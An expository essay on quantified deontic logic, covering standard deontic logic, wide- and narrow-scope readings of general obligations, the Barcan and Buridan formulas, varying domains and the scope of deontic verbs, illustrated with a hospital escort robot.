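# Quantifiers and obligation in deontic logic: why some ought-inferences fail, and what follows for specifying the duties of autonomous agents

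## Ideal worlds, quantifiers and monotone inference

Deontic logic studies which conclusions follow from sentences about obligation, permission, prohibition and related notions, typically expressed with words like "ought", "must" and "may". These words behave much like "necessarily" and "possibly", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces the comparison back to the tenth century in Islamic thought and to before the fourteenth in Europe. Ernst Mally built a first symbolic system in 1926, and Georg Henrik von Wright launched the field in its present form in 1951.

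Computer scientists took an interest in deontic logic because machines, too, sometimes fail to do what they ought to do. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* gives the example of a library database with the constraint that borrowers return books within three weeks, which some borrowers will break. A late book creates a contradiction if the database treats the constraint as a fact, whereas treating it as an obligation lets the system register a violation and go on reasoning about what to do next.

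Many duties are general. "Every patient ought to be escorted" combines an obligation with a quantifier, a word like "every", "some" or "no" that relates one group of individuals to another. Logicians have good theories of obligation and of quantifiers separately, but combining the two creates a difficulty. Replacing one predicate with another is often safe in an ordinary quantified sentence, but it can fail when the predicate is inside an obligation. Explaining why requires the possible-worlds account of "ought" and the theory of monotone inference.

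### Standard deontic logic

The benchmark system is standard deontic logic (SDL), which adds one symbol, O, to ordinary propositional logic. O is read as "It ought to be that ...". If A is the sentence "Ada is escorted", then OA is "It ought to be that Ada is escorted".

The semantics works with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. (Deontic logic is neutral on what such worlds are made of; sets of sentences will do.) Relative to any given world, some worlds are ideal: in them, everyone meets every requirement in force at the world one started from. Then:

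- OA is true at a world w exactly when A is true in every world that is ideal relative to w.
- PA, "It is permissible that A", is true at w exactly when A is true in at least one world that is ideal relative to w.

So "ought" is a kind of "all" and "may" is a kind of "some", but they range over worlds rather than ordinary things. Carr (2016), in *Deontic Modals*, introduces both words as quantifiers over ideal worlds.

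The word "ideal" is slightly too strong here, because an ideal world can contain illness, bad weather and people who do no more than is required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "acceptable" worlds instead. It also describes a variant that ranks worlds from better to worse and counts the best ones as ideal. This gives the same clause for O, provided that there are always best worlds.

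Permission is the dual of obligation, so each can be defined from the other using negation. A is permissible (PA) if and only if its negation is not obligatory (¬O¬A). A is forbidden when O¬A holds, and optional when neither OA nor O¬A holds.

The semantics also needs seriality, the condition that every world has at least one ideal world relative to it. If a world had none, every sentence would be vacuously true in all of its ideal worlds, so everything would be obligatory there, including contradictions, and nothing would be permissible.

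SDL also has a presentation as a proof system, with two axioms about O on top of propositional logic:

- K: O(A → B) → (OA → OB)
- D: OA → ¬O¬A

The system also includes modus ponens and the rule RN, under which OA is a theorem whenever A is. Its axioms, K and D, give it the name KD. Both axioms are valid in the semantics. For K, suppose that A → B and A are both true in every ideal world. Then, by modus ponens, B is true in every ideal world. For D, suppose OA is true at w. By seriality there is an ideal world v, and A is true at v. So ¬A is false at v, and O¬A is therefore false at w.

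Axiom D is contentious because it rules out conflicts of duty. If a robot is ordered to stay at the door of ward 3 at noon and to be in the X-ray department at noon, no world is ideal according to both orders. SDL therefore treats the pair as inconsistent, although a badly run hospital could easily issue both. McNamara and Prakken report that many philosophers think SDL fails to account adequately for genuine moral dilemmas. Carr regards the possibility of such conflicts as a question for ethics, with the logician choosing a system to fit the answer. RN is also disputed. Von Wright rejected it because it makes tautologies obligatory, such as that Ada either is or is not escorted. Its defenders mostly treat it as a technical convenience.

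In SDL, OA does not imply A. In the logic of necessity, whatever is necessary is true, because the actual world is one of the possible worlds. But the actual world need not be one of its own ideal worlds, and it usually isn't, because someone has broken a rule. SDL also does not imply that whatever happens is permissible. McNamara and Prakken describe SDL as a standard logic of necessity with "what is necessary is true" replaced by the weaker "what is obligatory is permissible".

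The derived rule of inheritance will matter more than any of the axioms. Under this rule, if A logically implies B, then OA implies OB. The proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose that A → B is a theorem.
2. By RN, O(A → B) is a theorem.
3. By K and modus ponens, OA → OB is a theorem.

In the semantic version, if A implies B, then B is true in every world where A is true. So if A is true in all the ideal worlds, B is too.

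Inheritance has two immediate consequences. O(A ∧ B) implies OA, so a duty to do two things includes a duty to do each. OA also implies O(A ∨ B) for any B, which many people have found odd. Several of the field's classic paradoxes depend on inheritance.

The rule requires A to imply B *logically*, so it is not enough for the conditional A → B to happen to be true. A useful intermediate case is when A → B is true in every possible world but is not a truth of logic. Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently reduced obligation to necessity. In Kanger's version, OA means that, necessarily, if all normative demands are met, then A. On this definition, □(A → B), "necessarily, if A then B", is enough to infer OB from OA. The definition also extends the oddity of RN, because it makes everything necessary obligatory, not only the truths of logic.

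People still build on SDL's clause for O, although the system is old and has well-known defects. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) carries the clause over into the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change things. There, a formula is obligatory in a situation s when it holds in every situation that is "deontically accessible" from s. In the paper's example, a door ought to be locked when it is locked in every accessible situation, whether or not it is locked in s.

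### Predicates and the hospital

Propositional logic treats "Ada is escorted" as a single unit. To express "every patient", the language needs names, variables, quantifiers and predicates. A predicate's extension is the set of individuals it is true of. In a language with O, a predicate has one extension for each world, so Ada may be a patient in one world but not in another.

A hospital has a robot that accompanies people through the corridors. The predicates *patient*, *in ward 3* and *escorted* (by the robot) are enough for most purposes. There are two people. Ada has a bed in ward 1 for a planned operation, and Ben is a cleaner who works in ward 3. In the actual world, w, a colleague left a floor wet against the rules, Ben slipped on it, and he is lying in ward 3 with a broken ankle. The robot has been idle all day. In the ideal world, v, the colleague dried the floor, Ben is cleaning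 ward 3, and the robot escorts Ada.

| Predicate | Actual world w | Ideal world v |
|---|---|---|
| patient | Ada, Ben | Ada |
| in ward 3 | Ben | Ben |
| escorted | nobody | Ada |

World v is the only world that is ideal relative to w, and v is also ideal relative to itself. Ada is escorted in v but not in w, so at w she ought to be escorted but is not. The model represents this violation without contradiction.

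Some sentences have different truth values in the two columns. "Every patient is escorted" is false at w and true at v. "Everyone in ward 3 is a patient" is true at w, where the only person there is Ben, a patient, and false at v, where Ben is there as a cleaner.

The same table shows why inheritance needs a logical implication. At w, the conditional "If Ada is escorted, then Ben is a patient" is true because Ada isn't escorted. "Ada ought to be escorted" is also true at w, but "Ben ought to be a patient" is false there because he isn't one in v.

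In the usual notation, "Every patient is escorted" becomes ∀x(Patient(x) → Escorted(x)), which means that for every individual x, if x is a patient, then x is escorted. Evaluating such formulas takes a little care when they contain O, because a variable may be inside an obligation while its quantifier is outside. The textbook *Logic 2* handles this by making truth relative to both a world and an assignment, which pairs each variable with an individual and stays fixed from one world to another. To evaluate O Escorted(x) at w with x standing for Ben, we check whether Ben himself is escorted in v. He isn't, so the formula is false for Ben, whether or not he is a patient in v.

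This very small model has some artefacts. It has only one ideal world, so "all ideal worlds" and "some ideal world" are equivalent, and everything permissible is also obligatory. For instance, Ben ought to be in ward 3 merely because he is there in v. Adding a second ideal world in which Ben works in ward 5 would make his being in ward 3 optional, as it should be. The model also satisfies O(OA → A), "It ought to be that what ought to be the case is the case", because v is ideal relative to itself. SDL does not require every ideal world to be ideal relative to itself.

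The model makes two other deliberate simplifications. First, it has a constant domain, meaning that the same individuals exist in both worlds. *Logic 2* concedes that this assumption may seem questionable but keeps it at first because it simplifies the semantics. The assumption would be hard to maintain in a maternity ward, where births add individuals. Second, O applies to states of affairs, so "It ought to be that Ada is escorted" leaves open who has to see to it, and the robot is mentioned only inside the predicate. McNamara and Prakken point out that personal obligations seem to require representing the person and what that person can bring about, which SDL doesn't do.

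### Upward and downward positions

The theory of monotone inference starts from the idea that a quantifier expresses a relation between two sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) gives these definitions, for any sets A and B:

- "Every A is B" is true when A is a subset of B.
- "Some A is B" is true when A and B have at least one member in common.
- "No A is B" is true when A and B have no member in common.

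Set A comes from the restrictor, the predicate that says whom the quantifier ranges over. Set B comes from the main predicate, which says what holds of those individuals. In "Every patient is escorted" the restrictor is "patient" and the main predicate is "is escorted". (Linguists often call the main predicate the "scope" of the quantifier. The word has another job in discussions of "ought", where it concerns which operator governs which, so it is best to keep it for that.)

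A position in a sentence is upward monotone if replacing the predicate there with a more general one preserves truth, and downward monotone if replacing it with a more specific one does. A predicate counts as more general than another if its extension includes or equals the other's. In *New Logical Perspectives on Monotonicity*, van Benthem and Liu write the inference patterns with this inclusion as an explicit second premise. For example, if a quantifier Q is downward monotone in its restrictor, then Q(A, B) and C ⊆ A together imply Q(C, B). Stating the inclusion explicitly is useful because the problems discussed later arise from that premise.

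| Quantifier | Restrictor | Main predicate | An everyday inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | downward | upward | Every nurse owns a bicycle, so every night nurse owns a vehicle. |
| some | upward | upward | Some surgeon plays the cello, so some doctor plays an instrument. |
| no | downward | downward | No guest ate fish, so no elderly guest ate salmon. |

Each example makes both replacements at once, and the definitions show why they work. With "every", A lies inside B, and it still does if A shrinks or B grows. With "some", at least one individual is in both sets, and it stays in both if either set grows. With "no", the two sets don't overlap, and shrinking either one cannot create an overlap.

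The reverse steps fail. Every night nurse could own a bicycle without every nurse owning one. Some quantifiers also have positions that are neither upward nor downward monotone. "Most" is upward monotone in its main predicate, but its restrictor is monotone in neither direction. If most nurses own bicycles, it doesn't follow that most night nurses do, or that most hospital staff do.

In longer sentences, the direction depends on how the parts fit together. Negation reverses it, and so does the "if" part of a conditional. In ∀x(Ax → Bx), the restrictor A is downward because it comes before the arrow, while the main predicate B comes after it and is upward. Van Benthem and Liu give an example with one quantifier inside another. "Every pot has a lid" implies that every iron pot has a cover, because "pot" is in a downward position and "lid" in an upward one.

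The distinction also matters outside logic. English speakers accept "No one will ever succeed" and reject "Someone will ever succeed", and the standard explanation is that "ever" needs a downward position. In 2005, Bart Geurts and Frans van der Slik asked people to judge inferences that depend on the distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on quantifiers, the results largely supported an earlier conjecture that upward quantifiers are easier to process than downward ones.

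On the modern definition, "Every A is B" is true when there are no As, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Aristotle seems to have thought otherwise. He accepted the inference from "all A are B" and "all B are C" to "some A is C", which modern logic rejects because the conclusion requires there to be an A. On the modern definition, "every patient is escorted" is true in a world without patients, even if the robot stays in its charging bay.

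### Monotone quantifiers, monotone O, monotone consequence

In this subject, logicians use "monotone" in at least three easily confused ways. The core meaning is the same each time. *A Complete Calculus of Monotone and Antitone Higher-Order Functions* defines a function f as monotone when it preserves order, so that if a ≤ b, then f(a) ≤ f(b), and as antitone when it reverses order. The uses differ in which function is meant and what is being ordered.

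A position in a quantified sentence is a function that takes a predicate to the truth value of the sentence formed by putting that predicate in the gap. One predicate is below another when its extension is included in the other's, and falsehood is below truth. Icard and Moss illustrate this with "Some ... is nocturnal". Porcupines are rodents, so if some porcupine is nocturnal, some rodent is. A downward position is an antitone function under the same orderings.

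The operator O applies to whole sentences, which are ordered by implication, so A is below B when A logically implies B. O is monotone if OA implies OB whenever A is below B. This is the same property as inheritance. It does not involve "every" or "some", and in SDL it holds even for sentences without quantifiers.

A consequence relation relates a set of premises to the conclusions that follow from it. It is monotone when adding premises never removes a conclusion. Classical logic and SDL are monotone, but much everyday reasoning is not. From "Patients are to be escorted" and "Ada is a patient", a sensible person concludes that Ada should have an escort, but withdraws that conclusion on learning that the only robot has caught fire. Logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way are called nonmonotonic or defeasible. Researchers in artificial intelligence developed them to model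 common-sense reasoning, and McNamara and Prakken describe how deontic logicians then used them for duties that hold until a weightier duty overrides them.

These properties are largely independent, so we can infer little about the others when one fails. The restrictor of "most" is neither upward nor downward monotone, yet adding "most" to classical logic leaves the consequence relation monotone. Conversely, a defeasible system could keep inheritance, so that whenever it supports OA it also supports OB for every B that A implies. SDL with quantifiers has a monotone consequence relation and a monotone O, and the restrictor of "every" is downward monotone within each world. Even so, replacing "patient" with "in ward 3" inside an obligation can lead from a truth to a falsehood, because even if everyone in ward 3 is a patient at w, someone in ward 3 may not be a patient at v.

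## Two readings of "every patient ought to be escorted"

In "Every patient ought to be escorted", the word "patient" can belong inside the obligation or outside it, and English grammar leaves both options open. The two readings have different formulas:

- Wide-scope obligation: O∀x(Patient(x) → Escorted(x)). In every ideal world, the robot escorts everyone who is a patient in that world.
- Narrow-scope obligation: ∀x(Patient(x) → O Escorted(x)). Take anyone who is a patient in the actual world. The robot escorts that person in every ideal world.

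The first reading is a standard for the hospital, whoever its patients turn out to be. The second is about particular people, each of whom has a claim to an escort.

The readings have different truth values at w, the actual world of the hospital model. The wide-scope obligation is true, because Ada is the only patient in the ideal world v, where the robot escorts her. The narrow-scope obligation is false, because Ben is also a patient at w and the robot doesn't escort him in v.

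"Some patient ought to be escorted" has the same two readings, with "and" in place of "if":

- Wide-scope: O∃x(Patient(x) ∧ Escorted(x)). Every ideal world contains a patient whom the robot escorts.
- Narrow-scope: ∃x(Patient(x) ∧ O Escorted(x)). There is an actual patient whom the robot escorts in every ideal world.

Sometimes only one reading makes sense. "Some intruder ought to be outside the building" needs the narrow reading, because ideal worlds contain no intruders.

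### Three uses of "wide scope"

Here "wide" and "narrow" describe the scope of O, meaning how much of the formula it governs. Other authors use these terms for the scope of the quantifier, so their "wide-scope *every*" is ∀x(Ax → OBx), which is the narrow-scope obligation here. It is therefore safer to go by the formula than by the label.

Philosophers of rationality use the phrase in a third way, which involves no quantifiers. The debate associated with John Broome contrasts wide-scope requirements, O(p → q), with narrow-scope ones, p → Oq. Worsnip (2015), in *Narrow-scoping for wide-scopers*, explains that a person can satisfy a wide-scope requirement by making either the "if" part false or the "then" part true. Suppose Ada intends to catch the early train and believes that she must set an alarm to do so. She can satisfy a wide-scope requirement either by intending to set the alarm or by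 dropping her intention to catch the train. Under a narrow-scope requirement, she must intend to set the alarm as long as she intends to catch the train.

This third distinction is related to the first through an intermediate formula, which has the quantifier outside O and the conditional inside:

1. O∀x(Ax → Bx)
2. ∀xO(Ax → Bx)
3. ∀x(Ax → OBx)

The step from formula 1 to formula 2 swaps O with the quantifier, and whether it is valid depends on who exists in which worlds. The step from formula 2 to formula 3 applies Broome's contrast to one person at a time, and it depends on who is a patient in which worlds. If the same people exist in every world, formulas 1 and 2 are equivalent, so the whole difference between the wide and narrow readings comes from the second step.

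### Neither reading implies the other

The hospital model shows that the wide-scope obligation doesn't imply the narrow one. Changing the facts shows that the narrow one doesn't imply the wide one either. Suppose Ada is blind and is the only actual patient. The hospital has wrongly turned away Ben, who was due an operation. In the ideal world it admits him, and he walks to the operating theatre by himself, as he is entitled to do.

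| Predicate | Actual world | Ideal world |
|---|---|---|
| patient | Ada | Ada, Ben |
| escorted | nobody | Ada |

Ada is the only actual patient, and the robot escorts her in the ideal world, so every actual patient ought to be escorted. But the ideal world also contains another patient, who walks alone, so "It ought to be that every patient is escorted" is false.

The choice of reading affects how a general rule applies to a case. Calardo (2013), in *Non-normal Modal Logics, Quantification, and Deontic Dilemmas*, gives the example of a judge who reasons that all thieves ought to be punished, that Schulze committed theft, and that Schulze therefore ought to be punished. The inference is valid if the rule is ∀x(Thief(x) → O Punished(x)). It is invalid if the rule is O∀x(Thief(x) → Punished(x)), because Schulze may steal nothing in the ideal worlds, so the rule can hold there without his being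 punished. Deriving the conclusion from this wide-scope rule would require the further, implausible premise that Schulze *ought* to be a thief.

The two readings are equivalent if the domain is constant and the restrictor A has the same extension in the actual world w as in every world that is ideal relative to w.

To derive the narrow reading from the wide one, suppose O∀x(Ax → Bx) is true at w. Take any individual d who is an A at w, and any ideal world v. The extension of A is the same at v as at w, so d is an A at v. Every A at v is a B, so d is a B at v. Since v could be any ideal world, OBd is true at w.

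*From narrow to wide.* Suppose ∀x(Ax → OBx) is true at w. Take any ideal world v and any d who is an A at v. Then d is also an A at w, so OBd is true at w, and therefore d is a B at v. So at every ideal world, every A is a B.

Each half of the proof uses only half of the assumption about A. The first half of the proof requires every actual patient to also be a patient in the ideal worlds, which is false of Ben in the original model. The second half requires every patient in an ideal world to be an actual patient, which is false of Ben in the new model.

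For "some", the same assumptions support the inference in only one direction. If a particular patient ought to be escorted, then it ought to be that some patient is escorted. The reverse can fail even when the same people are patients in every world, because different patients may be escorted in different ideal worlds.

### *De dicto*, *de re* and who has to act

Medieval logicians called a modal claim *de dicto* if it was about a whole statement (a *dictum*) and *de re* if it was about a thing. In the modern test, as Calardo states it, a formula is *de re* if a variable is free within the scope of the modal operator, and *de dicto* otherwise. The wide-scope obligation is *de dicto* because O governs a complete sentence. The narrow-scope obligation is *de re* because the quantifier is outside O, which governs only "x is escorted", where x is free.

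Some philosophers doubted that obligation allows this distinction. Von Wright thought that deontic operators do not allow a choice between the two readings, and Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that they do not affect the range of quantifiers. Calardo grants that the distinction is still conceptually unclear for obligation. She suggests treating *de dicto* formulas as generic obligations, which set aside the question of whom they apply to, and *de re* formulas as contextual ones, which concern existing individuals. Whatever the distinction's philosophical standing, the two formulas have different truth values in the hospital model.

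The distinction between *de dicto* and *de re* differs from the distinction between "ought to be" and "ought to do". On the narrow (*de re*) reading, Ada ought to be escorted, but the formula doesn't place the duty on the robot, the nurses or Ada. Hilpinen and McNamara (2013), in *Deontic Logic: A Historical Survey and Introduction*, point out that the predicate may describe an action on either reading, so both can express something that people ought to do.

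Almotahari and Rabern show in *The Onus in ‘Ought’* how hard it is to recover the person responsible. "John ought to kiss Mary" puts a duty on John. "Mary ought to be kissed by John" could be true merely because Mary won a competition whose prize was a kiss from John, even if John has promised his wife not to kiss Mary. SDL gives both sentences the same formula because they describe the same event. One reply adds "John sees to it that" to the first sentence.

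Their harder case is the old maxim that one ought to be wronged by another person rather than wrong them. Formalised with the quantifiers outside O, it applies to every pair of distinct people. So it ought to be that Ben wrongs Ada rather than the reverse, and also that Ada wrongs Ben rather than the reverse. Among the worlds where one of them wrongs the other, each of the best would have to be a world where only Ben does wrong and also a world where only Ada does. No world meets both conditions, although the maxim seems coherent. Almotahari and Rabern argue that adding "sees to it that" doesn't help, and they leave open whether another repair might. Both quantifiers are already outside O, so the obligation already has narrow scope, but the formula still doesn't specify whose obligation it is. This is why some logicians index O to an agent.

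Peter Geach wanted to treat "ought to pay" as a predicate of a person, without any operator on sentences. Lokhorst (1999), in *Geach's Deontic Quantifier*, shows that standard logic can already define such predicates. An abstraction operator λ turns the formula O Pay(x) into the predicate "is an x such that it ought to be that x pays". In Lokhorst's system, "n ought to beat up m" and "m ought to be beaten up by n" are not equivalent, which seems to be the contrast Geach wanted. But this difference depends on names that can refer to different people in different worlds. If each name refers to the same person in every world, both sentences reduce to the same formula, and the difference between John's duty and what Mary deserves disappears.

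### Barcan, Buridan and their converses

The step from formula 1 to formula 2 swaps the order of O and a quantifier. There are four such swaps, two for "every" and two for "some". They are named after the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus and the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan. F can be any predicate.

| Principle | Formula | With a constant domain |
|---|---|---|
| Barcan | ∀xOFx → O∀xFx | valid |
| Converse Barcan | O∀xFx → ∀xOFx | valid |
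| Buridan | ∃xOFx → O∃xFx | valid |
| Converse Buridan | O∃xFx → ∃xOFx | invalid |

Suppose each person ought to be vaccinated. The Barcan formula then implies that it ought to be that everyone is vaccinated. This inference holds if the ideal worlds contain only people who actually exist, since each of them is vaccinated there. It fails if an ideal world also contains a newborn who is too young for the vaccine. In Hilpinen and McNamara's example, only ten people are left, and each of them ought to believe this because it is evident to all ten. If an ideal world contains other people, the premise doesn't imply that they believe it too.

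The converse Barcan formula fails when an actual person is missing from an ideal world. Suppose it ought to be that everyone has a doctor. Dana's parents met in this hospital while her mother was recovering after a drunk driver hit her. In the ideal worlds the driver stayed sober, the parents never met, and Dana doesn't exist. Everyone in those worlds has a doctor, but Dana doesn't have one there, so it is not true of her that she ought to have one. Calardo finds this formula less controversial than the Barcan formula, on the grounds that a generic obligation should apply to the actual cases. Dana is a difficult case for that view, since she is an actual person and the obligation doesn't apply to her.

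The Buridan formula takes us from a duty concerning a particular person to a general one. If Ada ought to be rescued, then it ought to be that someone is rescued. This inference holds as long as Ada exists in every ideal world, since she is then someone who is rescued there. Hilpinen and McNamara stipulate that a predicate is true only of individuals who exist in the world in question, so the inference is always safe for a simple predicate like "rescued". It can fail for a negative predicate like "not woken at night". If Dana doesn't exist in any ideal world, then she isn't woken at night in any of them, but it doesn't follow that every ideal world contains someone who isn't woken.

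The converse Buridan formula fails even when the same people exist in every world, and two people and two ideal worlds are enough for a counterexample. Ada and Ben are drowning, and the lifeguard can reach only one of them. Neither has the better claim. In one ideal world he rescues Ada, and in the other he rescues Ben. Someone is rescued in each ideal world, so someone ought to be rescued. But neither swimmer is rescued in both, so there is no one in particular who ought to be rescued.

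The corresponding inference about permission also fails. Replacing F with ¬F in the converse Buridan formula and contraposing gives ∀xPFx → P∀xFx, which means that if each person may do something, then it is permissible that they all do it. Hilpinen and McNamara give the counterexample of Casa Paco, a restaurant that may legally seat 40 customers. Everyone is permitted to have dinner there, but not all at once. Hilpinen and McNamara trace the tragedy of the commons to the same failure, since people can together cause an unacceptable result by each doing what they take to be permissible.

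Their lifeboat example shows a problem with accepting the principle. If everyone will drown unless someone leaves the boat, it may be obligatory that someone leave. The converse Buridan formula would then imply that a particular person already has the duty to go. The passengers would have no reason to draw straws, and at least one of them could not act heroically by volunteering, because she would only be doing her duty.

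### People who exist in only some worlds

Logicians have two ways of handling newborns and people like Dana. In a varying-domain model, each world has its own set of existing individuals, and "every" and "some" range over the set for the world where the sentence is evaluated. A constant-domain model has one set for all worlds. *First-Order Intensional Logic* (Fitting 2003) calls quantifiers in the first kind of model actualist and those in the second possibilist, because a possibilist "everyone" includes those who could exist but don't.

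The Barcan formula corresponds to domains that never grow as we move to an ideal world, and its converse corresponds to domains that never shrink. Fitting reports an early result that a formula is valid in constant-domain models exactly when it is valid in all varying-domain models in which both the Barcan formula and its converse are valid.

He also shows that the choice between constant and varying domains matters little. A model with a constant domain can simulate one with varying domains if we add a predicate E for "exists", because ∀x(Ex → ...) then has the effect of "everyone who exists in this world". The vaccination case becomes an inference from ∀x(Ex → O Vaccinated(x)) to O∀x(Ex → Vaccinated(x)). The premise and conclusion are the narrow and wide readings, with "exists" as the restrictor. So the problem of the newborn is a special case of the problem of Ben, who is a patient in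 one world but not the other.

If "patient" can be true only of people who exist, then giving it the same extension in all the relevant worlds ensures that the patients exist in all of them. The wide and narrow readings are then equivalent even without a constant domain. Fitting's models allow predicates to hold of things that don't exist, so in those models the constant domain is a separate assumption.

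In *Simple Quantified Deontic Logic* (2023), Jeffery argues for a constant domain because ideal worlds are supposed to guide us. They must therefore be ways the actual world could go, now or in the near future. A utopia in which nobody has ever done wrong doesn't help someone decide what to do next. So ideal worlds share our past, including its failures, and contain the same things as the actual world. Jeffery also wants to keep classical quantifier logic and protect ordinary moral reasoning, which constantly applies general principles to particular people.

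The attractive part of the proposal is the shared past, which resolves Dana's case because her parents have already met and no available future undoes that. The shared past also changes the original hospital model, in which v was a world where the colleague dried the floor, because once Ben has slipped, every ideal world contains Ben with a broken ankle.

But it doesn't establish a constant domain, because decisions made today affect which babies are born in the near future. A maternity ward can have a duty to weigh every newborn, including those not yet conceived. James Forrester had raised a similar objection about preserving resources for remote posterity, and Jeffery responds by denying that we have duties to people who don't exist yet. On Jeffery's view, each generation owes something to its immediate children, who will owe the same to theirs. This chain of duties might explain why we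 should preserve forests, but it is less convincing for nuclear waste, which could stay harmless for many generations and then injure people whom no one now alive will meet.

Jeffery gives more ingenious replies to two of Forrester's other objections. If there ought to be a law, Jeffery says, the proposition that ought to become law already exists. If Christopher ought to build a cathedral, the idea of the cathedral already exists, and building it adds the stones. These replies preserve the constant domain by including abstract objects in it, so its appeal depends on how many such objects one already accepts.

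Suppose Jane ought to help all the children whose names are on a list, and Tomas's name is on it. Forrester denies that Jane therefore ought to help Tomas, because Tomas's name may be missing from the list in the ideal worlds. Jeffery answers with Lou Goble's rule that a name or description inside an obligation refers to whatever it picks out in the actual world. Calardo explains the motivation for the rule with a case in which Jones owes $20 to whichever homeless person begs from him first in 2006, and this turns out to be Smith. Jones ought to give Smith the money, even if someone else would have begged first in an ideal world.

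Goble's rule works for Smith but doesn't help Tomas. It ensures that "the list" refers to the same piece of paper in every world, but that paper can have different names on it in different worlds. The extension of the predicate "has a name on the list" can therefore vary even with a constant domain and a fixed reference for "the list".

### Barcan without agreement between duties

In logics weaker than SDL, the Barcan formula may fail even with a constant domain. Calardo studies such logics because they tolerate conflicts of duty. Her semantics replaces SDL's single relation between worlds with several, each of which can represent a separate standard, such as the orders of one superior. OA is true when at least one standard has A true in all its ideal worlds.

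Suppose the ward sister orders the robot to escort Ada at noon, the consultant orders it to escort Ben at noon, and the robot can escort only one person at a time. Ada and Ben are the only people in every world. Each of them ought to be escorted at noon, Ada by the sister's standard and Ben by the consultant's. But neither standard requires an escort for both, so "it ought to be that everyone is escorted at noon" is false. The Barcan formula therefore fails even though the same people exist in every world. Its converse still holds, because a standard that requires an escort for everyone requires one for Ada and one for Ben.

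When domains vary, the converse formula needs a further condition, and Calardo's is weaker than the one SDL needs. If every standard has some ideal worlds, it is enough that for each standard there is another, at least as strict, in whose ideal worlds every actual person exists. For example, Dana can be missing from some of the worlds that the sister's orders allow, as long as a stricter standard allows only worlds in which she exists.

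Calardo gives two reasons for wanting both Barcan formulas. They allow the usual logic of quantifiers, and they make conflicts between obligations explicit. Suppose each employee ought to leave a burning building, but it ought to be that someone stays behind to shut off the oxygen supply. The Barcan formula turns the first claim into "It ought to be that everyone leaves", which plainly conflicts with the second.

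That benefit is hard to keep in these weaker logics. Calardo reports that, in a related semantics with a constant domain of more than one individual, the Barcan formula can be valid only if OA and OB together imply O(A ∧ B), which is the principle these logics were designed to drop. With that principle, an order to stay and an order not to stay combine into an obligation to do the impossible, and by inheritance everything becomes obligatory. For a hospital whose staff give the robot incompatible orders, giving up the Barcan formula looks like the better choice.

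### The actual-world restrictor

Tomas's list suggests a third reading. Jane's duty is about the children whose names are actually on the list, even if the ideal worlds contain a different list. We can express this by leaving the restrictor inside O but evaluating it at the actual world. We write this restrictor as @A, which is true of someone in any world exactly when A is true of that person in the actual world.

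For "every", O∀x(@Ax → Bx) is equivalent to the narrow-scope obligation if the domain is constant. Both are true exactly when everyone who is actually an A is a B in every ideal world. The formulas differ only in the order in which they quantify over people and worlds.

For "some" the order matters, and O∃x(@Ax ∧ Bx) differs from both of the earlier readings. Suppose the hospital has two patients, Ada and Ben, and needs one of their beds. Both are well enough to leave, and either bed will do. Someone who goes home is no longer a patient. There are two ideal worlds:

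| Predicate | Actual world | First ideal world | Second ideal world |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient | Ada, Ben | Ben | Ada |
| at home | nobody | Ada | Ben |

A nurse who says "One of the patients ought to be at home" is right, but neither of the earlier formulas agrees with her.

- Wide-scope: O∃x(Patient(x) ∧ Home(x)) is false, because no ideal world contains a patient who is at home.
- Narrow-scope: ∃x(Patient(x) ∧ O Home(x)) is false, because Ada is in hospital in the second ideal world and Ben is in the first.
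- Actual-world restrictor: O∃x(@Patient(x) ∧ Home(x)) is true, because each ideal world has one of the two actual patients at home.

With a constant domain, the narrow reading implies the third, since a patient who ought to be at home is at home in every ideal world. The wide reading doesn't imply it, because the only patient the robot escorts in the ideal world may be someone the hospital has turned away in the actual world. It then ought to be that some patient is escorted, but the obligation concerns none of the actual patients.

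Linguists know this kind of reading from verbs like "want" and "think". Someone can think that a linguist in the corner is drunk while taking everyone in the corner for philosophers. In deontic logic, the closest view is that "ought" is extensional, meaning that an ought-statement stays true or false when one description of a person is replaced with another of the same person. Parent and Pichler, in *Ought with Definite Descriptions*, ask whether a logic can treat "ought" this way while keeping other modalities sensitive to descriptions and preserving the difference between what is and what ought to be. They give a perspectival account of obligation within a logic of conditional duties. Such accounts concern expressions for single individuals, as Goble's rule does, whereas @ applies to predicates. The three readings also differ in which predicates can replace one another, even though @ doesn't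 change who actually satisfies a predicate.

### How deontic verbs take scope

Linguists have studied scope most closely with negation, where switching the order of negation and obligation changes the duty. "John doesn't have to leave" means that he has no obligation to leave (¬OA), while "John shouldn't leave" means that he has an obligation not to leave (O¬A). The negation sits in much the same place in both sentences, so the difference must come from the verbs.

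Iatridou and Zeijlstra, in *On the scopal interaction of negation and deontic modals*, sort the English verbs of obligation into two groups. "Must", "ought" and "should" take scope over negation, while "have to" and "need to" take scope under it. Verbs of permission always take scope under negation, so "John may not leave" is ¬PA, which is equivalent to O¬A because permission is the dual of obligation. The pattern recurs in other languages, but verbs that dictionaries give as equivalents can differ in scope. German *muss nicht* means "doesn't have to", so translating it as "must not" in a hospital handbook would turn the absence of a duty into a prohibition.

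Their explanation uses polarity. "Ever" has to be in a downward position, such as the one under negation, while some words are the opposite and can't be interpreted under negation. Iatridou and Zeijlstra propose that "must", "ought" and "should" are of this second type. These verbs and "have to" all start below negation in the sentence's structure and take scope there if they can. "Have to" can, but "should" has to take scope from a higher position. Homer also classes "must" and "should" this way, along with "supposed to". In *Deontic scope restrictions beyond polarity*, Yanovich objects that polarity alone can't account for the full range of languages, and would add restrictions on meaning that come from how speakers used an expression before it became a verb of obligation.

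Negative quantifiers are relevant to rules about patients. "Nobody has to drive" has only one reading, that no person has a duty to drive. Iatridou and Zeijlstra find two readings when the negative phrase is the object. "He has to do no homework tonight" most naturally means that he doesn't have to do any homework. But if a child has to get no new toys for a while, in order to see how other people live, the duty is to go without new toys.

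On the polarity account, "should" always takes scope over the negation in "no one". Rabern and Todd (2023), in *A puzzle about scope for restricted deontic modals*, challenge this with the sentence "No one should stay if they are infected." On its natural reading, "they" refers back to "no one", so each person's duty depends on that person's own infection. This requires "no one" to take scope over the "if" clause. But on a widely held theory, the "if" clause is part of "should" and limits the worlds under consideration. "No one" must then take scope over "should" as well, contrary to the polarity account. Rabern and Todd conclude that, unless the conflict is only apparent, either the polarity account or this theory of "if" clauses is wrong about the sentence.

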